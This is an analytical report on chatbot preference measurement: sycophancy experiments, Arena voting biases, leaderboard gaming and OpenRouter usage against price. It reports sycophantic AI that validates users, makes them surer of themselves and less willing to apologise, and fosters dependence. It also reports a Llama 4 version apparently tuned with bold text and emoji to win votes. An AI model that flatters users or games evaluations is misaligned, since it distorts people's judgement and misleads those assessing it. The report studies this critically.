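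OpenAI says that after two days of watching feedback and early usage, it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It doesn't report that people stopped using the new version. Its published principles for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy. In effect, the company overruled the favourable ratings and usage from its A/B test because of later complaints and its own idea of a good assistant. It has since promised to block launches on the basis of testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good.

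OpenAI still aimed to increase daily use. In August 2025, it released GPT-5, which was less validating. Some users said it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

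### What flattery does to people's judgement

OpenAI's accounts don't show what the flattery did to users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which reports three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that sided with either the poster or the forum.

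In the third experiment, 800 people talked to GPT-4o about a real conflict from their past. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite (instructions in an earlier preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

The table shows the estimated effect of flattering replies compared with critical ones, in points on seven-point scales.

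| Experiment | Quality of reply | Would use again | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral wording | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People rated the flattering replies higher and were more inclined to come back, but they became surer of themselves and less willing to apologise or change. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received critical ones. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that participants described the flattering and critical versions as objective about equally often, so asking users whether the AI was fair wouldn't have exposed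 the problem.

These experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they came back. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some people may have been right to feel more confident. The experiments also compared an AI that approved with one that disapproved, so the gap could be due to the criticism as much as the flattery.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, addressed that last problem by adding a neutral AI, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment, 500 people each had a short conversation with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, without knowing which was which, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. They chose the flattering AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected from an even split. The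 people who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their choice reflected how the conversation felt, so a developer would be wrong to treat it as a judgment of the advice.

The same team ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Some had no AI, and the rest discussed personal problems with one of the three versions in 12 sessions. People with the flattering AI found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one did, and felt better after them. But on an exploratory measure, they were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The time they spent with other people didn't change. Participants received a bonus for finishing all the sessions, so their attendance isn't evidence that they would have come back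 unpaid.

In a further experiment with 1,099 people, participants were no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict after a single flattering conversation than after a neutral one. Some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the critical AI persuading people that they were at fault. This is only a possibility, because the two teams asked different questions.

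### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes she no longer enjoys. If the same thing happened with chatbots, people would keep returning even as their enjoyment faded.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tests for this pattern among 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and tried to build a relationship. To measure liking, participants rated how engaging and likeable the AI was after each conversation. The main measure of wanting was how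 sad they felt when conversations ended, which they reported each week. All scales ran from 0 to 100.

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had grown to like the cold versions more. A developer who collected ratings only on the first day would have greatly overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so it may partly be an ordinary reaction to something ending.

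Kirk and colleagues also looked at each person's trend and found that 23.0% wanted the AI more while liking it less. They call this a signal of dependency, but the percentage alone is weaker evidence than it seems. Wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so about 28% would have shown both if the two trends were unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one.

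The trial can't show whether these people would have come back by choice, because the researchers set the schedule. People who had used a warm version expressed more interest in AI companionship afterwards, by about 6 points. To test behaviour, the researchers let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end. Forty-four percent did, but the average rates for warm and cold versions did not clearly differ.

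### Later reflection, task success and wellbeing

Anyone who claims that ratings and behaviour were both misleading needs some other standard for whether users were well served. Without one, they may only be objecting to other people's tastes. The users who missed the older, warmer ChatGPT could fairly ask why OpenAI's testers should know better than they do what makes a good conversation.

Later reflection leaves more of the judgement to the user than the other candidates do. A developer could ask people a week after a conversation whether it was worth their time and whether they would take the same advice again. This comes closest to the considered preference in the chips example, and it fits OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Ratings changed over the course of Kirk and colleagues' trial, which suggests that waiting would add information. But reflection is still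 a stated preference, and flattery may distort it. If a chatbot has convinced someone that she was right to cut off her sister, she may be just as pleased with the advice a week later.

Task success depends less on how the user feels than ratings or return visits do. For some tasks it can be checked directly, such as whether a program passes its tests or a tax return has the right total. Where such a check exists, it should usually outweigh both the rating and the return visit, since people can misjudge even how long their own work took. None of the flattery or companionship experiments had such a check. When participants rated how helpful an AI was, they were giving another opinion. A quarrel has no answer that can be checked this way, so Cheng and colleagues used a Reddit forum's verdict, which reflects one community's norms. A user can also succeed at the wrong task, as when a chatbot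 helps her write exactly the furious message she asked for.

Researchers can measure wellbeing with established questionnaires on loneliness, depression and general mood. After four weeks, Kirk and colleagues found practically no difference in emotional health between people who used warm and cold versions of a chatbot (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05). Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattery made no difference to how people felt overall. These results count against the idea that people came to want warm chatbots because the chatbots were improving their lives. They aren't evidence of harm either, and an enjoyable chatbot isn't a failure just because it doesn't make people less lonely.

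Wellbeing also has many causes besides chatbot use. In a month-long OpenAI and MIT study of 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The MIT Media Lab warns that such links are correlations, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used ChatGPT more.

The right standard depends on what the person came for. Task success is best for code or paperwork, and wellbeing is most useful for detecting harm among people who spend hours a day with a companion chatbot. Personal advice is the hardest case, because the chatbot may have changed the user's own reflection. A researcher could repeat the experiment on real conflicts with people whose disputes are ongoing, then ask both sides a month later whether things had improved. Flattery would be much less likely to influence the other person's answer, because they never talked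 to the chatbot.

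## What does an arena vote measure, and does it predict later satisfaction?

An arena vote shows which of two answers someone preferred moments after reading them. The large studies of arena votes can't show whether that person would be happier using the winning model for a month, because their data end with the vote. The studies do show what influences voters and how consistent people's verdicts are over time, both of which affect how well a vote could predict satisfaction.

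### From a prompt to a score

The best-known arena is Chatbot Arena, which its organisers now call Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Visitors enter a prompt, read two anonymous answers and can continue the conversation before voting for either answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The organisers filter out conversations that mention a model or its maker to keep the comparison blind.

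By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 arena votes. The average conversation had only 1.3 turns, so most votes were cast after a single prompt. Chiang and colleagues found that the votes agreed well with experts' judgements, which is good evidence that visitors weren't voting at random, although the experts were also comparing answers they didn't have to use.

The organisers turn the votes into one score per model with the Bradley–Terry model, the same method that developers use for reward models. Leaderboards usually stretch the scores so that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

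$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two models' scores. If A leads by 50 points, the power of ten is about 0.75, so A should win 1 ÷ 1.75, or 57%, of the votes that pick a winner. The expected share is 64% for a lead of 100 points and 91% for a lead of 400.

Up to August 2024, about 19% of Arena votes were ties and 17% were "both are bad", so only about 64 of every 100 votes between A and B would pick a winner. A 50-point lead implies a 57% win rate, which would give A about 37 of those 64 votes and B about 27. If the analyst counts every tie and every "both are bad" as half a win for each side, the 57% includes those half-wins. The same lead then means about 39 votes to 25, or 61% of the votes that pick a winner.

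A score also doesn't show whether either answer was any good. If those who picked a winner split 57 to 43, a score fitted to decisive votes would be the same whether visitors rejected both answers half the time or never. That difference would matter a great deal to someone choosing a model for everyday use.

### Bold text, length and vocabulary

Voters respond to how an answer looks and reads as well as what it says. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models in Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They reconstructed the text each voter saw and measured its formatting, length and vocabulary. They then added the differences in these features between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula, which already allows for some models being more popular than others.

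The table shows how an answer's odds of winning changed when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than the other answer. The estimates come from the 127,092 votes that had every measurement.

| Feature | Change in odds of winning | Chance of winning an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
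| Headings | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Emoji | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| Lists | +1.7% (not significant) | 50.4% |

The researchers measured vocabulary variety as the share of different words in each run of about 50 words, which keeps long answers from scoring lower just for being long. A high score may partly reflect technical or specific terms, which can be a sign of a more useful answer.

The formatting features are hard to separate because long answers tend to have more of all of them. Bold text went with 27% higher odds of winning when analyzed alone, 19% after adjusting for other formatting, and 11% after also adjusting for length and language. Individual votes are also hard to predict, since a formula fitted with all these features and the models' identities picked the winner in only 64% of the votes used to fit it. Much of the remaining variation presumably depends on the prompt, the content and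 the voter.

Small advantages add up because models have consistent habits. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for all the features, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places in the ranking. Compar:IA's public leaderboard makes a similar adjustment by default. In July 2026, the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

It isn't clear whether the raw or the adjusted ranking is better. Clear headings may win votes because they impress people, or because they help people find what they need. If better models also tend to organise their answers better, adjusting for formatting removes some evidence of quality. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of ability. For the 38 models they could match, the rank correlation was 0.72 for raw votes, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting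 and 0.64 after all the adjustments, so there is no sign that adjusting brings the ranking closer to ability. The researchers recommend publishing both versions and say that separating the two explanations would take an experiment that changes the presentation but not the content.

Whether a vote predicts later satisfaction also depends on how long an advantage lasts. In conversations with one user message, more bold text went with 15.8% higher odds of winning, but in longer ones the odds were only 3.1% higher. The increase for more varied vocabulary hardly changed (16.2% and 13.7%). Perhaps people stop noticing bold text as a conversation goes on, much as the appeal of a warm companion chatbot faded over four weeks in the British trial. But voters choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different tasks or read more carefully from the start.

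### Votes between near-copies

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that a single score per model is enough to predict every contest. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They added a multiplier, *k*, to the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = k \times \frac{\ln 10}{400} \times (R_A - R_B)$$

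If the ordinary formula were right, *k* would be 1 for every kind of pair. Relative to unrelated models, it was 1.37 for two versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A 50-point lead between two versions therefore means winning about 60% of decisive votes instead of 57%. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% expected from their results against other models.

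This is probably because people compare near-copies on the few details that differ. Suppose two versions of a model write almost the same email, but only one includes the meeting date. Most voters will pick that one. If the email without the date came from an unrelated model, it might also be shorter and friendlier, and some voters would pick it for those reasons. Pairs of models with more similar wording did have more decisive votes, which fits this explanation.

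The size of the effect is uncertain. Related models also tied more often, and when Bakshi and colleagues included ties, the figure for versions fell from 1.37 to about 1.2. In a newer and much smaller set of votes, it was 1.23 (95% interval 0.97 to 2.37), so those votes alone are also consistent with no effect.

Correcting the scores hardly changes the order of the leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. No model moved by more than 8 points. A developer comparing a new version of a model with an old one would still do better to collect direct votes between the two than to rely on their leaderboard scores. In simulations, about 260 such votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within about 3 percentage points.

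Even when one version beats another in a lopsided vote, users may not be much happier with the winner. Voters see the answers side by side, which makes a small difference easy to spot. Someone who has only the new version has nothing to compare it with and may never notice the improvement.

### Llama 4 Maverick and selection for votes

Developers have strong reasons to seek votes. Willison, who blogs about language models, pointed out that Arena scores were being used to judge billions of dollars of investment. If voters like a certain style, a developer can train a model to produce it.

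Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, became the best-known example. Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data, says that Meta tuned a version of Maverick specifically to dominate the leaderboard. When someone asked that version what time it was, it replied with bulleted options, bold text and emoji instead of a simple answer. Surge has a commercial interest in criticising free votes, and one reply doesn't show how the model usually behaved. But bold text and emoji were also associated with more votes in the French data.

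*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used data on 2 million votes and 243 models to examine how developers could gain an advantage on Arena. It found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in one month before releasing Llama 4. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of all the versions they tested, so they could publish only the best ones. The version on the leaderboard also wasn't guaranteed to be the one the public could use. If the two differ, even a fair score may be a poor predictor of how satisfied users will be.

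The highest of many scores tends to be inflated by chance. Suppose 27 versions of a model are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, so a model that is level with a rival would appear to win 53% of decisive votes.

Arena replied that the effect was smaller and temporary. It put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It objected to a claim that private testing could add more than 100 points, because that number came from a simulation in which the researchers had picked the amount of random variation. Arena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and allowed any developer to test as many versions as the site could handle. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena planned to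 mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes after release.

New votes correct for luck once they far outnumber the old, lucky ones. They can't correct for tuning, because a version that wins because voters like emoji will keep winning after release. Arena says that any sizeable gain has to come from substantial improvements to the model, and that it is good to help developers find their best models. This is fair if "best" means most likely to win votes, but such an improvement may not help someone who only wants the answer to a simple question.

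Arena also gives developers data they can train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the site's data. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, and its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't show how many human votes a model would gain. This objection seems right, but the experiment still shows that a model can learn a lot about which answers are preferred on Arena-style prompts.

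Arena and Singh and colleagues disagree less than it seems about the share of open models. Arena says its critics put the share at 8.8% and that the true figure is 40.9%. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and a separate 29.7% for models whose weights are public but which are not fully open. The total, 38.6%, is close to Arena's figure. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Singh and several colleagues work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena is defending its own product.

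### Harsher verdicts on the same models

People may change their verdict on a model even if the model stays the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for this in 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models with fixed versions, such as dated releases or models with published weights, so any change in the verdicts on a pair had to come from the voters, their prompts or how the site presented and ran the models.

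The table shows the average monthly change within the same pair of models, in percentage points.

| Verdict | Average share | Monthly change, whole period | Monthly change, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

Voters increasingly rejected both answers, but when they did pick a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the start. Across the 14 pairs of models often compared in both 2023 and 2024, "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and they became more common for every pair. In 2023, the stronger model's share of wins fell by as much as 9 points before levelling off, but there were far fewer votes that year, so the 2024 figures are better evidence.

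A change in who was voting can't explain all of the increase. Among voters whom Chen and colleagues could follow for at least a month, the share rejecting both answers rose by 1.90 points a month. The share of newcomers rejecting both answers on their first recorded vote also rose, by 1.25 points a month. Changes in the prompts don't seem to explain the increase either. Adjusting for the prompts' language, content and difficulty reduced the main estimate only from 1.71 to 1.63, and it was still 1.30 for easy English prompts.

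These checks have limits. The researchers identified voters by network address, which several people can share. They didn't have the text of the prompts, so people may have been asking harder questions in ways the difficulty labels missed. They also can't tell whether voters expected more or had become better at spotting mistakes. Experience played some part, because people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers than less experienced voters in the same month.

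Satisfaction is probably closer to the "both are bad" verdict than to the choice of a winner, because someone using a chatbot at work usually sees one answer and has to decide whether it is good enough. If standards rise with every new release, a model can stay ahead of its rivals while its users become less happy with it.

Votes across the whole site show that arena scores can rise without a matching rise in satisfaction. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last. Visitors in 2024 might still have been much unhappier if the site had offered them only the models of 2023.

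Rising standards also make it risky to compare satisfaction ratings from different years. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models in the comparison as a reference. Suppose users reject 15% of a product's answers in January and 20% in April. If rejections of the reference models rose from 17% to 22% over the same period, the product probably hasn't got worse. The method worked well in the Arena data. For the 18 models with enough votes to test, rejections of pairs that included them rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. After the researchers subtracted the trend in pairs without the model being tested, only 0.19 points remained.

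### Satisfaction with whole products

A survey can ask about the whole experience of using a chatbot, including price, app design and how well it remembers earlier conversations, which arena voters don't judge. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) collected 388 responses from chatbot users in late 2025, mostly through Reddit and professional networks. People rated each product they had used in the past six months from 1 (extremely dissatisfied) to 5 (extremely satisfied). The comparisons between products use the 237 responses from the second wave.

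| Product | People rating it | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45 | 3.80 |
| ChatGPT | 139 | 3.78 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 3.78 |
| Gemini | 88 | 3.51 |
| Grok | 26 | 3.50 |
| Mistral | 19 | 3.32 |
| Llama | 21 | 2.95 |

Ratings differed statistically significantly across the seven products, mainly because Llama's were low, but no single pair differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Awan and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between benchmark rankings and satisfaction, and that factors such as the interface may matter more once models are good enough.

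The survey can't establish this, because the groups were small and the researchers didn't compare the ratings with Arena scores or any other ranking. If votes followed satisfaction perfectly, and ratings formed bell curves with the spread seen in the survey, a 50-point lead would correspond to a gap of about a quarter of a point in average satisfaction. With 45 people rating Claude and 139 rating ChatGPT, the survey would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a gap that size, even without the correction. Arena scores could therefore still predict satisfaction fairly well, even though the top three had similar ratings.

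People had also chosen the products they rated. Someone who disliked Claude may have stopped using it before the survey, and someone who writes code may have picked a different product from someone who writes essays. If everyone used the product that suited them, the products could have similar ratings even if one of them would win most votes from a random group of people.

The survey suggests that satisfaction depends on things an arena vote leaves out. ChatGPT users rated its interface a more important reason for using it (4.06 out of 5) than the quality of its answers (3.55). People whose first AI chatbot was ChatGPT gave it an average of 4.16, while those who started with another chatbot gave it 2.82. That difference of 1.34 points is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated products. The researchers suggest that people judge later products against their first, but the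 two groups may also differ in other ways, such as how demanding they are.

More than 80% of respondents used at least two products. A person may prefer one model for code and another for letters, so even an accurate overall ranking could be a poor guide to which one will satisfy them on a particular day.

### From a vote to a month of use

Awan and colleagues suggest comparing Arena scores with later satisfaction in future work. They propose tracking a group of users over time and checking whether their satisfaction rises when the scores do. If users' standards also rose, the results would be harder to interpret, since satisfaction could stay flat while the models improved.

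Following individual voters would be a more direct test, but none of these studies does it. Chen and colleagues could follow a voter only when that person voted on Arena again from the same network address, and the Compar:IA data don't identify users. Copilot Arena comes closer, but its votes don't show whether programmers kept the code they chose.

A company whose chatbot offers several models could run the test by asking 1,000 users to compare two models blind on ten of their own prompts, then giving each person one of the two at random for a month. About half would get the model they had mostly voted for. If votes predict satisfaction, those people should be happier with their model at the end of the month than the others, and perhaps use it more. With about 500 people in each half, the company could usually detect a difference of 0.2 points on a five-point scale like the one in the survey.

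Random assignment is important, since people who could choose their model might use the one they had voted for more simply because they already believed it was better. The company would also need to keep both models unchanged and hide their names for the whole month, or it could end up measuring their reputations.

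## Do arena rankings match which models people use?

On the available evidence, arena rankings only loosely match which models people use. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Of the ten models that processed the most text there in one week of late October 2026, only one was in the top ten of Arena's text leaderboard four weeks later. Arena's voters may still have been right about which answers were better, since price could also explain the difference. Visitors to Arena pay nothing for either answer, whereas developers on OpenRouter pay for most models, and at least four of the ten they used most were free or cost about a cent per task.

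### What OpenRouter counts

OpenRouter ranks models by the total number of tokens (words or parts of words) in their requests and replies. A model's token share is its portion of all the tokens on the platform. OpenRouter also publishes each developer's share of requests. It warns that neither count measures users or spending. OpenRouter leaves out requests that customers keep private.

Usage can look different when measured in tokens rather than requests. In the week beginning October 19, OpenAI's models handled 18.5% of text requests and Anthropic's handled 5.5%. But the companies' most-used models processed similar numbers of tokens that week, 9.0 trillion for GPT-6 Luna and 8.2 trillion for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's customers may have been sending much longer requests.

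In early 2025, the average model on OpenRouter received 734 million tokens a day in prompts and wrote 55 million in reply, according to *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025). Token share therefore depends heavily on how much text people send, which may have little to do with whether they liked the output. A coding agent that reads 100,000 tokens of a project 200 times in a day uses as many tokens as 2,000 people who each use 10,000 in a chat. An agent that fails and tries again also uses more tokens than one that succeeds the first time.

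The biggest group missing from the data is people who use ChatGPT and other chat apps, because their messages go straight to the developer. Companies that buy directly from a developer are missing too. Aubakirova and Midha (2025), announcing the study *State of AI*, said OpenRouter was processing just over a trillion tokens a day, compared with about 8.6 trillion on OpenAI's own service for developers. Fradkin says some popular apps, such as Cursor, don't appear to use OpenRouter.

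The customers who remain are mostly app developers, often at young companies. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that programming accounted for nearly half of recent tokens, and role-play and technology for roughly 15% each. Arena describes its text leaderboard as a test of everyday chat, so the two rankings reflect different people and different tasks.

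### Winning the vote at ten times the price

Models that voters like about equally can have very different prices. On Arena's leaderboard of November 22, 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 1,504 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 1,498, so voters who picked a winner between them should split 51 to 49. Claude Fable 5 cost $40 per million tokens and Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $3.

Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern with another measure of quality, an index from the company Artificial Analysis that combines eight tests of knowledge, maths, coding and other skills. Open models, which any company can download and host, cost 87% to 90% less than closed models with the same index score. In a 2026 journal version, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis again found a difference of about 90%.

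A simple model shows what such a price gap could do to use. Suppose model A wins 57% of free votes against model B but costs ten times as much. If people weigh quality as the voters did, and also care about price, then

$$\frac{\text{use of A}}{\text{use of B}} = \frac{\text{votes for A}}{\text{votes for B}} \times \left(\frac{\text{price of B}}{\text{price of A}}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here β is the coefficient on the logarithm of price, and a higher β means people care more about price. If β is 1, the ratio is 57/43 divided by 10, or about 0.13, which gives A about 12% of use. All these numbers are illustrative.

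| β | A's share of use | A's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 81% |
| 1 | 12% | 57% |
| 2 | 1% | 12% |

The vote and the usage are consistent here. Most people think A's answers are better, but most of the use goes to B because A isn't ten times better. When β is 1, A's share of spending equals its share of the vote, so A would rank first by spending even though B would be far ahead by tokens. OpenRouter also ranks the leading models for each task by their share of spending, which may be a fairer comparison with votes than token counts are.

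Under the same assumption, A could cost only a third more than B and still get half the use. A model that cost ten times as much as its rival would need a 400-point lead on Arena's scale to be used as much.

Two real models are close to the example. Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena in November with 1,527 points, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro had 1,481, a gap that implies Gemini would win 57% of decisive votes between them. Arena describes MiMo's price as a tenth of Gemini's. But it also lists the median cost of a task as 5 cents for Gemini and 1 cent for MiMo, so people may actually pay closer to five times as much for Gemini. At that ratio, Gemini's share of use in the simple model would be about 21% instead of 12%.

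### How much do customers care about price?

Demirer and colleagues estimated that when a company hosting an open model raised its price by 1% relative to other hosts of the same model, it processed about 1.1% fewer tokens, a price elasticity of −1.1. These customers were choosing between hosts of one model, so the figure doesn't show how much they would pay for better answers and doesn't support a β of 1. Part of the drop may not have been the customers' choice, because they can let OpenRouter's software pick the host, and the software takes price into account.

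Comparing different models is harder because better models tend to cost more and attract more use. Without adjustment for the model, the estimated elasticity was only −0.55.

Customers in 2025 also seem to have cared less about price than the example assumes. Open models had about 25% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025, 45% in August and 25% again in December. (Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that the share stayed below 30% throughout, which these figures contradict.) With a β of 1, an open model would get 91% of use if it were as good as a closed one and cost a tenth as much. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may miss important quality differences, or that customers may distrust open models because of privacy, brand or a lack of support.

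In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund estimates that Chinese open models alone went from a small fraction of use in March 2026 to more than half by the summer. He also estimates that tokens nearly tripled while OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60%. Together, those two changes would raise revenue by about 20%, which is hard to reconcile with his estimate of 29% growth a month, so the figures are best treated as rough. They still suggest that token counts can be a poor guide to spending.

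A free offer is a cleaner example because the model stays the same. In the October week, the free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash processed 12.6 trillion tokens and the paid version 1.5 trillion. By the last day, the free version had dropped out of the daily top ten. Use of the paid version had doubled from the day before, but the two versions together processed at most 1.3 trillion tokens that day, compared with a daily average of 2 trillion over the week. A limit on the free version would explain the drop, although OpenRouter doesn't give a reason. Arena votes couldn't have predicted this, because voters judge the answers and both versions presumably gave the same ones.

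How much quality people buy also depends on the task. In late 2025, the models people used for programming averaged 0.51 on the index, and those they used for translation averaged 0.32. The best available model scored above 0.7, but about 90% of tokens went to models at or below 0.6. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million prompt tokens for search engine optimisation, $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. Legal mistakes can be expensive, so a low price doesn't necessarily mean that quality is unimportant.

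### Customers who stay with one model

Some customers keep using a model after a rival has overtaken it. Fradkin found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, even though Gemini was cheaper, at $1.25 per million prompt tokens compared with $3 for Claude. Gemini also did better on a coding test, scoring 72.9% compared with 60.4% for Claude without extended reasoning. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had strengths the test didn't measure, or that coding tools worked better with it. The comparison is a little unfair to Gemini, because at first developers had only a free version that limited how often they could use it.

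Customers switched quickly between versions of the same model. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new version rose, while use of GPT-4o and DeepSeek hardly changed. Use of Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without an obvious fall in use of any of its rivals. A model's use can therefore depend on how many customers its predecessor had, or on whether it attracts new kinds of work, as well as on how it compares with competitors. These are before-and-after comparisons, so a large app joining OpenRouter in the same week could have distorted them.

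Businesses often rely on one model. In Demirer and colleagues' data from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the share of firms using several models in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still concentrated more than 90% of their usage in a single model. The researchers think the firms were trying out the other models rather than using each for a different job.

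Fradkin seems to find the opposite, since popular coding apps such as Cline and Roo Code used a mix of models. But thousands of programmers may use one app, and each could have a favourite model that they rarely change.

The 100-trillion-token study that Aubakirova and Midha announced also found persistent use. In the full paper, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), who work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, report that some groups of early users stayed with a model far longer than later adopters. They attribute this to an early fit between the model and those users' needs. The study tracks use, cost and retention but doesn't set out to score the models' quality, so it can't show whether these users stayed with the better model.

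### Arena scores and use side by side

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) compare use with arena votes in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*. They matched 213 of the 408 models in their OpenRouter data to Arena scores. The matched models accounted for 71.3% of tokens between January 2025 and September 2026. Demirer and colleagues used an index and Fradkin cited a coding test, so neither study makes this comparison.

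Models within 150 points of Arena's leader received 70% of tokens. Raman and colleagues say they counted models they couldn't match to Arena's rankings as outside this range. If so, nearly all the tokens they could match went to models within the range, and people rarely used models that voters would consider far behind.

But 150 points is a wide range, since the leader would win 70% of decisive votes against a model at the bottom of it. On the November leaderboard, the range included DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was 91 points behind the leader and, according to Arena, cost a hundredth as much. The 70% figure would be the same whether customers mostly chose the leader or mostly chose DeepSeek. New models also tend to score well and to attract developers who want to try them, so newness may explain some of the agreement between rankings and use.

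A rank correlation between arena scores and use would be more informative, but nobody seems to have published one. The next best option is to compare the two full lists, though they are about four weeks apart. OpenRouter's figures are for the October week and Arena's are from November 22. These are the models in OpenRouter's top ten that have a clear match in Arena's list.

| Model | Tokens in the week | Place on OpenRouter | Arena score or rank | Median cost per task |
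|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 13.8 trillion | 3rd | 1,476 | $0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.2 trillion | 7th | 1,507 (5th) | $0.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, free version | 5.5 trillion | 8th | 124th | – |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 5.3 trillion | 9th | 1,448 | $0.01 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model in the top ten both on Arena and by tokens on OpenRouter. Nemotron ranked 124th on Arena but eighth by tokens, and the most obvious explanation is that it was free. Two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked first and second on OpenRouter, with 52.8 trillion tokens between them.

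The four-week gap doesn't fully explain the mismatch. On October 28, within days of the OpenRouter figures, Gemini 4 Carbon was already first on the leaderboard that Chiang and colleagues started, but it wasn't in OpenRouter's top ten. The difference between chat and coding doesn't seem to explain its absence either, because the model also led Arena's ranking for software and IT in November, although only by a point.

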